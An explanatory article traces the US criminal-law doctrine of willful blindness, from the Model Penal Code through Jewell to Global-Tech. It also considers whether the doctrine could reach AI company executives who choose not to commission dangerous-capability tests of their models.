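# Willful Blindness: How US Criminal Law Treats Deliberate Ignorance, and Whether It Would Reach AI Executives Who Decline to Test

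## What does it mean in criminal law to act "knowingly"?

Willful blindness is a doctrine of US criminal law under which a court may treat a person as having known a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. Judges also call it "deliberate ignorance" or "conscious avoidance". It is a way of proving knowledge when another crime, the underlying offense, requires that the defendant acted "knowingly", and is not a crime in itself. Prosecutors have used it against drug couriers and company executives. It also raises the question of whether an AI executive who suspects that a model can do something dangerous, and chooses not to have it tested, could count as knowing. The answer depends first on what "knowingly" means in the ordinary case, where the defendant has not avoided learning the facts.

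### An act and a state of mind

A crime usually has two parts, a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*), which is the state of mind that the prosecution must prove alongside the act. According to scholars cited in *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a Congressional Research Service overview, the maxim that an act is not culpable unless the mind is guilty dates back about a thousand years.

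For much of that time the guilty mind meant something like an evil motive. Judges then worked out separate requirements crime by crime, and the vocabulary grew to match: "willfully", "maliciously", "wantonly", "feloniously", sometimes for the same state of mind and sometimes for different ones. A commission that Congress set up in 1966 found 78 different mental-state terms in Title 18, the main collection of federal criminal statutes, and no consistent pattern in their use. (For a limited class of regulatory offenses, prosecutors need not prove any mental element at all.)

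The American Law Institute tried to clear up this mess with its *Model Penal Code*, adopted as an official draft in 1962, which cut the list to four levels of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the differences with an example about baseball fans at a crowded rooftop restaurant after a game. In each version, a glass falls from the roof and hits someone below.

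- Purpose: a patron throws the glass at a fan of the other team, hoping to hit him. Causing that result is the patron's "conscious object", in the phrase of the *Model Penal Code*.
- Knowledge: a patron drops the glass onto the crowd with no particular wish to hit anybody, but is practically certain that it will.
- Recklessness: a patron sets the glass on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that someone will knock it off, and leaves it there anyway. The risk must also be unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
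- Negligence: a patron sets the glass on the same ledge and the risk never crosses his mind, though it should have. Here too the lapse must be gross, so ordinary clumsiness is not enough.

The glass falls the same way in both ledge cases, which differ only in whether the patron was aware of the risk. Knowledge and recklessness differ in degree, because both patrons see the danger but the one who acts knowingly is nearly sure the harm will happen.

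The glass example concerns a result, which the patron's conduct brings about. Many crimes depend instead on a circumstance, a fact that already exists when the defendant acts, such as a victim's age or the contents of a bag. The Code's basic definition of knowledge is simpler for circumstances, requiring that the person be aware that they exist.

The Code is a model text for legislatures, and its provisions bind a court only where a legislature has enacted them. Its drafters wanted legislatures to rewrite their criminal statutes using only the four terms, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains. New Hampshire, for example, has enacted a provision under which a person is guilty of a felony or misdemeanor only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as the particular offense requires (New Hampshire General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*).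 Foster cites a count of thirty-four state enactments that drew on the Code in some part. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) puts the number of states whose provisions on mental states show its influence at twenty-five. Congress never broadly adopted those provisions, and federal statutes still contain no general definition of "knowingly". Federal judges consult the Code for guidance but do not have to follow it.

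### The courier who never looks

Suppose a stranger pays a man to carry a sealed parcel across the country. The man thinks it probably contains drugs, and he could open it, but he deliberately doesn't. If "knowingly" means with certainty, he can truthfully tell a jury that he did not know what he was carrying. He may well be reckless, but recklessness is not enough under a statute that requires knowledge. Under the Code, proof of a more blameworthy state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less blameworthy one, but not the reverse. He would therefore be acquitted, and other couriers would have an incentive to avoid checking their parcels.

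Courts do hear cases close to this. In *United States v. Delreal-Ordones*, the defendant had traveled by Amtrak from Los Angeles toward Dodge City, Kansas, with more than a kilogram of methamphetamine in a suitcase. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find knowing possession if the defendant had "deliberately blinded" himself to the drug's presence there. They convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 121 months. On appeal, he argued that the evidence had not justified instructing the jury on that theory.

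Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code treats a person as knowing a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he actually believes the opposite. A courier who thinks his parcel very likely holds drugs therefore counts as knowing that it does, but one who sincerely believes it holds watches does not, however foolish the belief. The section does not require avoidance, so the first courier counts as knowing even if he had no chance to look inside. Federal courts took a somewhat different approach in cases from *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the leading early case, to *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), where the Supreme Court required both a belief in a high probability that the fact exists and deliberate actions to avoid learning the truth.

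According to Foster, some commentators complain that lowering the bar from certainty to high probability makes the line between knowledge and recklessness, for circumstances, depend on telling a high probability from a substantial risk. The Code attaches no number to either phrase. A courier who puts the chance of drugs at nine in ten is presumably on the knowledge side of the line, and one who puts it at one in five on the recklessness side, but it is hard to say where between them the line falls. Real couriers also seldom think in odds, which makes the distinction harder to apply.

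To act knowingly, a defendant usually must know the facts, not the law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners, gives the general rule that a defendant acts knowingly if he is aware of the facts that make his conduct criminal, even if he does not know that it is unlawful. Which facts he must know varies by statute. The Sixth Circuit's *Defining the Crime and Related Matters*, a chapter of model jury instructions for the federal courts of Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, gives two examples. In a 1986 case about contraband cigarettes, the government had to prove only that the defendant knew the physical nature of what he possessed, not that he knew about the unpaid tax. In a 1985 case about food stamps, by contrast, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant knew that his acquisition or possession of the stamps was unauthorized. Because the required knowledge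 varies, the committee that drafts the Sixth Circuit's instructions no longer uses a general definition and advises judges to spell out the mental element separately for each crime.

### Proving what someone knew

Even under a strict definition of knowledge, jurors do not have to take a courier's word for what he knew. A judge who follows the Sixth Circuit's model instruction tells them that nobody can read another person's mind, and that they may infer a defendant's state of mind from what he said, what he did and how he acted. Lawyers call this circumstantial evidence. Suppose the courier accepted $5,000 for a day's travel, bought his ticket under a false name and asked a friend how police dogs find drugs. A jury could conclude, without any special doctrine, that he actually knew he was carrying drugs.

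Willful blindness matters in a narrower set of cases, where jurors might believe the courier when he says he did not know. The Sixth Circuit therefore allows a judge to instruct the jury on it when the defendant denies guilty knowledge and the evidence also supports an inference that he kept himself ignorant. The court has said that even then, judges should use the instruction "sparingly".

In *Mari v. United States* (1995), the court held that mistakenly giving the instruction was harmless as a matter of law, because the government had presented enough evidence of actual knowledge. Two years later, in *United States v. Monus*, it explained that if there was no evidence of deliberate ignorance, an appeals court must assume that the jurors followed their instructions and did not convict on that ground. That assumption is hard to check because an ordinary guilty verdict comes without reasons.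 Nobody outside the jury room can tell whether the jurors thought that the courier knew or that he had taken care not to. The same evidence often supports both conclusions, as a false name on a ticket does. It is therefore difficult to say how many convictions depend on willful blindness, even among those where the judge mentioned it.

### Why the judge's words matter

Jurors decide the facts, and the judge tells them what law to apply. Before they deliberate, the judge sets out each element of the crime, explains any term with a special legal meaning, and tells them that the government must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. Most judges start from a pattern instruction, a standard text drafted by a committee, and adapt it to the case. The instruction on willful blindness is nicknamed the ostrich instruction.

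Even a plain word like "knowingly" can confuse jurors. In *People v. Ayala* (2022), a weapons case decided by the Illinois Appellate Court, jurors had asked the trial judge to define "knowingly possessed" and to say whether it meant that the defendant was aware that the items were in his possession. Illinois has a pattern definition of "knowingly", but neither side proposed using it. The judge replied that the jurors had all the instructions and should continue. They convicted Ayala on three counts, and he received concurrent ten-year terms.

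Appeals depend on the wording of jury instructions largely because appeals judges can check that wording against the law. They did not watch the witnesses, and they are reluctant to second-guess the jury's view of the facts. In *United States v. Baird* (1998), the Sixth Circuit found plain error where a trial judge had failed to define an essential element, and it repeated a warning that "common English words often will have peculiar legal significance". The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, once compared a trial judge's instruction on state of mind with its own pattern text, which lets jurors weigh only statements that the defendant actually made. The court held that the "minimal difference" between the two was "of great legal significance".

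A conviction can stand even when the judge departs from the pattern instruction. The Sixth Circuit's ostrich instruction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant saw the fact as highly probable and deliberately closed his eyes to it. The judge also tells jurors that carelessness, negligence or foolishness is not enough. In *United States v. Prince* (2000), the trial judge instead used the phrase "strong suspicion" and left out the high-probability language and the warning about carelessness. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the instructions as a whole still required proof of knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt and did not let jurors infer knowledge from negligence alone. *Prince* came eleven years before *Global-Tech*, and leaving out the same words today would probably carry a greater risk of reversal.

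### What a capability test is

For an AI company, the nearest thing to opening the parcel is a capability test, which evaluates whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, reports several. Experts worked through weapons scenarios with a version of the model trained without the usual safeguards, and scored how much it helped them from 0 to 4. On a separate set of virology questions, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations, and outside evaluators ran others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the nonprofit METR, SecureBio and Accenture among those the company works with. To commission an outside test, a developer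 typically gives the evaluators early access to the model, has them sign a confidentiality agreement and offers to pay them. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), payment never depends on the result. A developer can decline a test by not ordering it or by refusing the access it requires, and then there is no result to know. Developers keep some room to do this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. Anthropic may skip costly work, such as trials of how much a model improves people's performance, for models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its risk assessment. Testing also leaves some uncertainty. OpenAI treats a single round as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better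 tools and prompting methods may later draw out more.

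## How did US courts come to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge?

English judges developed the rule first. It emerged around the start of the 1860s and was firmly established by the end of the century, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The judges used several names for it, including "wilful shutting of the eyes", "purposely abstaining from ascertaining" and "connivance". The legal scholar J. Ll. J. Edwards listed these in a 1954 survey of the cases, which Judge James Browning quoted in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). In the stock example, an innkeeper believes that guests are gambling in his back room and arranges never to go in there.

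### A customs collector and a bank president

One of the earliest American references to deliberate ignorance comes from the 1882 trial of the customs collector at Perth Amboy, New Jersey. He had certified a false payroll of boatmen for September 1879, which then went to the Treasury. His lawyers hinted that Washington would not pay for the office's janitor, ice, gas or carriage hire, so the office had listed the people who did that work as boatmen. The collector testified that he had left the boat service to his deputy and knew nothing of any fraud, but the deputy testified that the collector knew all about it.

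In *United States v. Houghton* (1882), Judge Nixon told the jurors that many people wrongly suppose a man may shut his eyes whenever he likes and then plead that he "does not see anything". That is a fair description of willful blindness. But Nixon added that once a man has facts that suggest asking, the law presumes he knows everything he could learn by asking. On that wording, a careless collector who never suspected anything could count as knowing, which is closer to negligence. Elsewhere in the same charge, Nixon told the jurors to acquit unless they were sure the collector was aware of the falsity. They found him guilty and recommended mercy, but it is hard to tell which standard they applied.

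The Supreme Court took up the subject seventeen years later, in *Spurr v. United States* (1899). Spurr was president of the Commercial National Bank of Nashville, which failed in March 1893. In the months before the failure, he certified four checks, totaling $95,641.95, drawn by a firm of cotton dealers whose account was overdrawn. Federal law made it a crime for a bank officer to do this "wilfully". The cashier and all his staff knew about the overdraft, but Spurr said he did not. According to the defense evidence, before certifying each check he asked the cashier, or the exchange clerk if the cashier was out, whether the money was there, and each time they told him it was.

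The trial judge told the jurors to acquit Spurr unless he actually knew about the overdraft or had shut his eyes to it "wilfully, designedly and in bad faith". They convicted him, and he was sentenced to two and a half years. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of a later instruction. When the jurors came back after several hours to ask for the law on certifying checks without funds, the judge read them the section that made the practice unlawful but not the one that made it a crime only if wilful. To explain what "wilful" meant, Chief Justice Fuller wrote that a court may presume an "evil design" if the officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of the account, or if he "is grossly indifferent to his duty" to find out.

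Both defendants were officials who signed documents and said they had relied on subordinates, so their position was much closer to a company executive's than to a drug courier's. But neither case produced a clear rule. Fuller's statement concerned bad purpose under a statute that punished "wilful" violations, and gross indifference covers people who never tried to avoid learning the facts. Later judges have disagreed about what Fuller's opinion established. The majority in *Global-Tech* treated it as an early endorsement of a concept similar to willful blindness. Justice Anthony Kennedy replied in dissent that the Court had never before held that willful blindness can substitute for knowledge when a statute requires it.

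Lower courts occasionally invoked the idea over the following decades. *Global-Tech* lists prosecutions of a railroad that gave a shipper an unlawful concession (1915), of a construction company that brought in contract laborers (1911), and of people who concealed a bankrupt's property (1930 and 1940).

### The Code's formula

Section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code* gave the idea a fixed wording in 1962. Under it, a person who is aware of a "high probability" that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless that person "actually believes that it does not exist".

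In a comment on a 1955 draft, which Browning reprinted in full, the drafters explained that they had in mind what British writers called willful blindness. They called it a "subtle but important question" whether a person in that position acts knowingly or only recklessly. They chose knowledge, for existing facts though not for future results, and they thought that this mostly wrote down what courts already did. In their account, courts usually inferred knowledge from proof that the defendant had notice of a "substantial probability", unless he showed an honest belief to the contrary. (The section itself has "high" where the comment has "substantial", and the two words need not mean the same thing.)

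The drafters were writing about willful blindness, but their formula does not require avoidance. It also excludes some people who did avoid the final proof. Rollin Perkins, who wrote a leading American textbook, complained about the case of a man who has notice that goods might be stolen, deliberately avoids finding out, and buys them with no belief either way. Perkins thought the law should punish him for receiving stolen property, but under the Code he would go free.

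### Three cases about possession

The Supreme Court used the formula in three cases between 1969 and 1973. In each, the trial judge had told the jury that it could infer guilty knowledge from the defendant's possession of an item. The Court had to decide whether that inference was sound enough to satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court reviewed a statute under which possessing marijuana was enough to prove that the possessor knew it had been smuggled into the country, unless he could explain the possession. The Court used the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge "as a general guide" and considered five ways a user might learn where his marijuana came from, such as asking the dealer or recognizing the packaging. It could not conclude that most users had learned the source in any of these ways, so it struck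 down the inference of knowledge.

A year later, in *Turner v. United States* (1970), the Court upheld a similar inference for heroin against a man who had about 275 small bags of it. Practically all heroin in the United States came from abroad, and the Court was confident that Turner was aware of the "high probability" that his did too. It added that people who deal in heroin will inevitably learn that it is smuggled "unless they practice a studied ignorance to which they are not entitled". The Court rejected the inference for the cocaine Turner also had, because American companies lawfully produced more cocaine than smugglers brought in, and thieves stole enough of it that Turner's might have been domestic.

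The defendant in *Barnes v. United States* (1973) deposited four stolen Treasury checks in an account he had opened under the name Clarence Smith. He told a postal inspector that he got them from people who sold furniture for him door to door, but he could not name any of those people. Justice Powell wrote that common sense showed Barnes must have known the checks were stolen, or "been aware of the high probability" that they were.

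These decisions supported the Code's formula as a measure of knowledge, but they did not settle whether a judge may tell jurors to convict a person who lacks knowledge because he avoided it. The Court came closest to settling it in *Turner*, where it cited *Griego v. United States*, a 1962 heroin case, after the phrase about studied ignorance. The Tenth Circuit had said in *Griego* that a defendant cannot rely on his lack of knowledge if he had a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the source of the heroin". Browning acknowledged in *Jewell* that none of the three Supreme Court cases had involved such an instruction, but he thought the implication "inevitable". That seems somewhat too strong, because a court can accept that awareness of a high probability amounts to knowledge without accepting that a purpose to avoid the truth does.

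### The car from Tijuana

Charles Jewell testified that he had sold his car for $100 to pay for a good time, then rented another for about $100 and drove to Mexico with a friend. In a Tijuana bar, a stranger who called himself Ray offered to sell them marijuana. They declined, and Ray offered $100 to anyone who would drive a car to Los Angeles for him. The friend refused and took the rented car home. "It didn't sound right to me," he said at the trial. Jewell accepted. Ray told him to leave the car at the address on its registration slip, with the keys in the ashtray.

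Jewell later told a federal drug agent that he had thought there was "probably something wrong and something illegal in the vehicle", so he had checked the glove box, the trunk and the space under the front seat before driving it. He found nothing and assumed that the people at the border would find nothing either. But he also testified that he "saw a void" in the trunk and "didn't know what it was", and he did not investigate further. The void was a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat, and it held 110 pounds of marijuana worth $6,250.

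A jury could interpret these facts in two ways. The first was that Jewell was lying and had planned from the start to bring a load of marijuana to Los Angeles and sell it. He and his friend could not properly account for about eleven hours of their trip, and the man who lived at the delivery address had sold the car a year earlier and had not seen it since. If the jurors believed this version, Jewell had actual knowledge and the prosecution needed no special doctrine. The second was that he was telling the truth, but had stopped looking just where he would have found out about the marijuana. If "knowingly" required certainty, jurors who believed him would have had to acquit.

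His lawyer asked the trial judge to instruct the jurors that, to convict, they must find that Jewell knew he possessed marijuana. The judge refused because the instruction suggested that "absolutely, positively, he has to know that it's there". He told the jurors instead that even if Jewell was not actually aware of the marijuana, the government could meet its burden by proving beyond a reasonable doubt that his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to disregard what was in the car and "to avoid learning the truth". The jury convicted him of knowingly importing marijuana and of knowingly possessing it with intent to distribute.

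### Browning's two justifications

Thirteen judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal together. They had taken the case to correct an imprecise phrase about the drug statute in one of the court's earlier opinions, a task Browning called "housekeeping". They agreed unanimously on the correction but split nine to four on the jury instruction. Browning wrote for the majority, which upheld the conviction.

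Browning gave two reasons for treating a willfully blind person as one who acts knowingly. His "substantive justification" was that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge (his term for actual knowledge) are "equally culpable", which philosophers and lawyers still dispute. His "textual justification" was that in ordinary speech a person "knows" things without being absolutely certain of them, so someone aware that a fact is highly probable already acts knowingly. He pointed to section 2.02(7) as adopting the same analysis.

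These reasons do not fit together well. If the case rests on equal blame, the willfully blind courier does not know what he is carrying, and the law punishes him as though he did because he is just as blameworthy. If it rests on the ordinary meaning of "know", he does know, and whether he avoided looking in the trunk should not matter. The jury instruction focused on avoidance, so the argument from equal blame supports it better. But a court enforcing a statute can justify its decision better by the meaning of the statute's words than by its own view of who deserves punishment, so Browning needed the argument from ordinary meaning.

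Browning also argued that requiring positive knowledge would turn deliberate ignorance into a defense, and that drug traffickers "would make the most of it". He thought juries could not solve this by disbelieving couriers and inferring that they knew, since many couriers can probably say truthfully that they have no positive knowledge of their load. A jury could then convict them only by misjudging an honest witness or ignoring the law. He added that four other federal appeals courts had approved deliberate ignorance instructions under various statutes, and that nobody had cited a contrary case.

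### Kennedy's dissent

Anthony Kennedy, who joined the Supreme Court twelve years later, wrote for the four dissenters. He agreed that there was enough evidence for a properly instructed jury to convict Jewell. But he wrote that when a statute requires knowledge, judges cannot substitute another state of mind, even one they consider equally blameworthy.

Kennedy also objected that the English doctrine relied too heavily on sight, as if a person could know only what he had seen. An innkeeper who stays out of the back room may know from other evidence what is going on there. He added that the authorities disagreed about whether recklessness was enough, and about whether jurors should ask what the defendant believed or what a reasonable person would have believed. Kennedy preferred section 2.02(7), which he read as "a definition of knowledge, not a substitute for it". He found three defects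 in the instruction when he compared it with that section.

The jury instruction did not say that Jewell had to be aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. Kennedy used the example of a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may consciously decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is completely innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains a controlled substance. Deliberately avoiding the truth is blameworthy only if the person already has a good idea of what it is.

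Browning replied in a footnote that the instruction implied the missing element. He reasoned that Jewell's ignorance could be "solely and entirely" the result of his own purpose only if Jewell was aware of facts that made the marijuana "all but certain". That does not follow, because the child with the package suspects nothing, even though only his own decision keeps him from knowing what is in it. The omission probably made little difference to Jewell, who had admitted thinking that there was something illegal in the car, but it matters more to a defendant who denies having been suspicious.

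Kennedy also objected that nobody had told the jurors to acquit if Jewell actually believed that the car held no drugs. Without that warning, they might have convicted him because a reasonable man would have searched more thoroughly. The Second Circuit had reversed a conviction the year before, in *United States v. Bright*, because the trial judge had refused to add such a warning. Browning had the better argument on this point, that a man who stays ignorant only because he is determined not to find out is unlikely to believe sincerely that there is nothing to find. Jewell's trial judge had also rejected the government's theory that negligence was enough, and had told the jurors that an act done by mistake or accident is not done knowingly. Still, Jewell had searched the car and found nothing, and a juror could conceivably have thought this gave him reason to believe it was clean. But his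 remark about the people at the border sounds more like he hoped any drugs were well hidden.

The last defect was that the instruction allowed the jury to convict Jewell even if he was "not actually aware" of the marijuana. Kennedy argued that true ignorance, however unreasonable, could never satisfy a statute that requires knowledge. Browning thought this begged the question. If "knowingly" covers a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable and consciously avoids confirming it, then a jury that finds this state of mind has found knowledge. This reasoning is a good defense of an instruction that mentions high probability, but a weaker defense of the one given at Jewell's trial, which did not mention it.

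Browning conceded that the instruction was not "a model in all respects". He thought the judge should have told the jurors more directly about both parts of the Code's formula, the high probability and the exception for a contrary belief. That would have cured the omissions Kennedy complained about. Their remaining disagreement was largely about procedure. Browning held that Jewell's lawyer had not objected on these grounds, so the court could reverse only for "plain error", an obvious and serious mistake. Kennedy pointed out that the lawyer had objected "strenuously" that the jury might convict Jewell just for failing to check the car properly. The lawyer had then asked for "an addendum" to the instruction, and the judge had cut him off. The majority therefore upheld the conviction without recommending the instruction's wording, and *Jewell* is weaker authority for that wording than for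 the general principle.

### Glanville Williams's warning

Both opinions cite the British scholar Glanville Williams, whose textbook *Criminal Law: The General Part* appeared in a second edition in 1961. Williams thought the rule "essential" and found it throughout the criminal law. He also called it "unstable", because judges "are apt to forget its very limited scope". In his view a court could properly find willful blindness only where "it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew".

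For Williams, a defendant was willfully blind only if he suspected the fact, realized that it was probable, and chose not to confirm it because he wanted "to be able to deny knowledge" if needed. In effect, he must have intended "to cheat the administration of justice". Williams believed that any wider definition would make willful blindness indistinguishable from negligence in failing to find out.

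The older American cases support him. Nixon described a man who closes his eyes, and a few lines later drifted into describing a general duty to inquire. Fuller put gross indifference next to deliberate ignorance. At Jewell's trial, the prosecution argued for a negligence standard, which the judge rejected. This can happen because jurors deciding whether a man deliberately avoided a fact will naturally think about what he could have done to discover it, and can easily end up blaming him for not doing it.

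Williams's definition is narrower than the Code's because it requires a motive. Suppose Jewell had thought it very likely that there were drugs in the compartment but left it alone because he was in a hurry. He would count as knowing under section 2.02(7), but he would not be willfully blind in Williams's sense, since he was not preparing a denial. Browning came close to Williams when he described the required state of mind as "a calculated effort to avoid the sanctions of the statute while violating its ...", but he did not include such a motive in the wording he recommended for juries.

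Both sides could cite Williams because he had defended the rule but also limited it. Browning quoted him to show that the doctrine had respectable support, and then quoted the "almost" sentence to reassure readers that it would not cover people who were merely careless. Kennedy quoted Williams's description of the rule as a "strictly limited exception" to the requirement of actual knowledge. Kennedy argued that an exception to that requirement is not itself knowledge, so judges should not add it to a statute that requires knowledge.

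Browning and Kennedy disagreed about the Code in a similar way. Browning relied on it to show that the law does not require certainty, which supported upholding the conviction. Kennedy agreed about certainty, but he read the Code as also requiring that the defendant be aware of a high probability that the fact was true and not actually believe otherwise. The jury had not been told about either requirement. Courts now generally expect juries to be told about high probability, so on this point Kennedy's view has lasted better than the result in the case.

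The Ninth Circuit reconsidered the *Jewell* instruction in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Four years later, in *Global-Tech*, eight justices of the Supreme Court adopted a test for willful blindness and quoted Williams's "almost" sentence in support. Kennedy, the only dissenter, quoted his own dissent in *Jewell* from thirty-five years earlier.

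## What does the Supreme Court's Global-Tech test require?

Global-Tech, the case that now defines willful blindness in US criminal law, was a civil dispute about a deep fryer. In the late 1980s SEB, a French appliance maker, invented a home fryer that stayed cool on the outside because a layer of air separated the metal pot from its plastic housing. SEB obtained a US patent in 1991 and later sold the fryer in the United States under its T-Fal brand. It was better than competing products and sold well.

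In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB, asked a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech Appliances, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its version would infringe anyone's patent, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent. In August he wrote that the fryer did not infringe any of the patents he had found, and Pentalpha started selling to Sunbeam the same month.

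Sunbeam undercut SEB's price, and SEB sued it in March 1998. Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the lawsuit in April, but Pentalpha went on to sell fryers to two more American companies, Fingerhut and Montgomery Ward. SEB settled with Sunbeam and then sued Pentalpha, alleging partly that it had induced its American customers to infringe the patent. A jury found for SEB after a five-day trial. Pentalpha argued that the evidence could not support the verdict on inducement because the company had not known about the patent until April 1998.

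### Why a patent case defined a criminal doctrine

The patent statute provides that "whoever actively induces infringement of a patent shall be liable as an infringer", and does not mention knowledge. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, compared this to saying that a salesman induced a customer to buy a damaged car. The salesman knew he was selling a car, but may not have known about the damage. Older patent cases were mixed on whether an inducer must know about the patent, so Alito relied on a 1964 decision about a neighboring provision, which covers people who sell components of patented inventions. The Court had held that those sellers must know about the patent, and Alito thought it would be strange to require less knowledge for inducement.

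This was a problem for SEB, which had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew about the patent before April 1998. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, had found enough evidence that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent, and it called such disregard a form of actual knowledge. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too weak but upheld the verdict under willful blindness, a doctrine from criminal law. Almost every federal appeals court had accepted the doctrine in criminal cases, and Alito saw no reason to keep it out of civil lawsuits about induced infringement, but he first had to define it.

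The Court decided only what SEB had to prove under one section of the patent statute. But Alito presented his definition of willful blindness as a description of criminal law, so lower courts could hardly treat it as a special rule for patents. The law professor Jason Rantanen (2011) wrote on the day of the decision that it might have "profound implications" well beyond patent law.

### The two requirements

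Alito wrote that the appeals courts described willful blindness in slightly different ways but appeared to agree on two basic requirements:

1. High-probability belief: a person must "subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists".
2. Deliberate avoidance: the same person must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

The word "subjectively" means jurors must decide what this particular defendant thought. Warning signs that would have alarmed a reasonable manufacturer are not enough if they did not alarm him, although jurors may well doubt his claim that they didn't. The test also requires him to have believed there was a high probability that the fact existed, a requirement Anthony Kennedy had complained was missing from the *Jewell* instruction.

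Unlike the *Model Penal Code*, this test requires that the defendant avoided learning the fact, and it has no express exception for a defendant who believed the fact was false. Alito quoted the Code's exception but may have thought it unnecessary, since somebody who believes that a fact is highly probable will rarely also believe that it is false. Kennedy thought that a person could recognize a high probability that a product infringes and still conclude that it does not.

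Alito wrote that the two requirements give the doctrine "an appropriately limited scope that surpasses recklessness and negligence". For example, a manager who copies a rival's fryer without thinking about patents, when he should have, is negligent. If he realizes there is a substantial risk that the fryer is patented and sells his copy anyway, he is reckless. He is willfully blind only if he thinks there very probably is a patent and also does something to avoid confirming it. If he has read the patent and understands that his fryer infringes it, he has actual knowledge.

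The Federal Circuit's standard of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" therefore had two faults. It was satisfied by a "known risk", which might be much smaller than a high probability. It also required only indifference, and a person can be indifferent without doing anything at all, whereas the Supreme Court wanted "active efforts" to avoid knowing. (Whether merely failing to ask can ever count as a deliberate action is a question that the opinion left to later courts.)

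The appeals courts had agreed less than Alito suggested. He quoted some of their wording in a footnote, and several of the quotations do not match his test well. The Fourth Circuit had approved an instruction that let jurors find knowledge if the defendant "purposely closed his eyes", which does not mention high probability. The Seventh Circuit had written that jurors may sometimes infer knowledge from "strong suspicion of wrongdoing coupled with active indifference to the truth", which sounds a lot like the standard Alito rejected. The Eighth Circuit counted ignorance as deliberate if facts had put the defendant on notice that crime was "particularly likely" and she "intentionally failed to investigate". The Supreme Court's test was stricter, at least on paper, than the standards in some of the decisions it came from.

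### The evidence against Pentalpha

The Court needed the doctrine only for Pentalpha's first eight months or so of sales to Sunbeam, because Pentalpha had notice of SEB's lawsuit from April 1998. Nobody disputed that Pentalpha knew its customers were selling the fryers in the United States. It claimed only that it didn't know SEB had a patent.

Alito did not formally sort the evidence between the two requirements, but some of it bears mainly on whether Pentalpha believed there was probably a patent. SEB's fryer was new to the American market and its sales were growing. Pentalpha knew this, because its chief executive, John Sham, testified that the company had done "market research" and gathered as much information as it could. It then copied everything but the cosmetic features, which suggests that it thought the technology was advanced and valuable. Sham was himself a named inventor on numerous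 US patents, so he would presumably expect a successful competitor to have protected its invention. That is a reasonable inference, but Alito cited no document or remark in which Sham said he expected to find a patent.

The evidence of deliberate avoidance came from two of Pentalpha's decisions. First, it copied a fryer made for an overseas market, and Sham knew that such products usually have no US patent markings. Alito called this "revealing", but it seems fairly weak on its own, because a Hong Kong company that wants to examine a fryer may buy one in Hong Kong. Second, Sham did not tell the lawyer whose design he was checking. This is much harder to explain innocently, because Sham could easily have mentioned SEB, and the lawyer could then have searched for that company's patents. Alito could not "fathom" any motive for withholding this except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability".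 When asked whether the lawyer would have done better if he had known, Sham did not really answer. He said that a patent search is not an "easy job" and that this was why he hired attorneys to do it.

Hiring a lawyer to search for patents did not protect Pentalpha. He did the search and wrote a favorable letter, but the company had not told him the fact most likely to lead him to the patent.

The case is a poor guide to how much evidence a prosecutor needs. The jurors never heard the two-part test. Kennedy described their instruction as based on whether Pentalpha "knew or should have known", which would cover negligence. Pentalpha asked for the chance to seek a new trial under the correct standard, but the Court refused because Pentalpha had not challenged the jury instructions in the court of appeals. The Court therefore had to decide only whether a jury viewing the evidence in the light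 most favorable to SEB could have found willful blindness. In a criminal trial, the jurors themselves must find that both requirements are met beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Kennedy dissents again

Kennedy agreed with the other eight justices that inducement requires knowledge of the patent, but he objected that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a statute's prohibition "by analogy". As in *Jewell*, he relied on the principle of legality, under which only the legislature decides what the law punishes.

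Kennedy found neither of the majority's justifications convincing. Alito had repeated the traditional view that willfully blind people are as culpable as people who know, and Kennedy replied that this was a difficult moral question for the political branches. He thought the view was irrelevant to patents even if true, because criminal law aims partly at retribution while patent law exists to promote useful invention. Alito answered in a footnote that he could not see how it would promote invention to protect people who encourage infringement and take deliberate steps to stay ignorant of the patents. Alito had also pointed out that the appeals courts accepted the doctrine, but Kennedy wrote that "counting courts in a circuit split" is not how the Supreme Court usually decides important questions of law.

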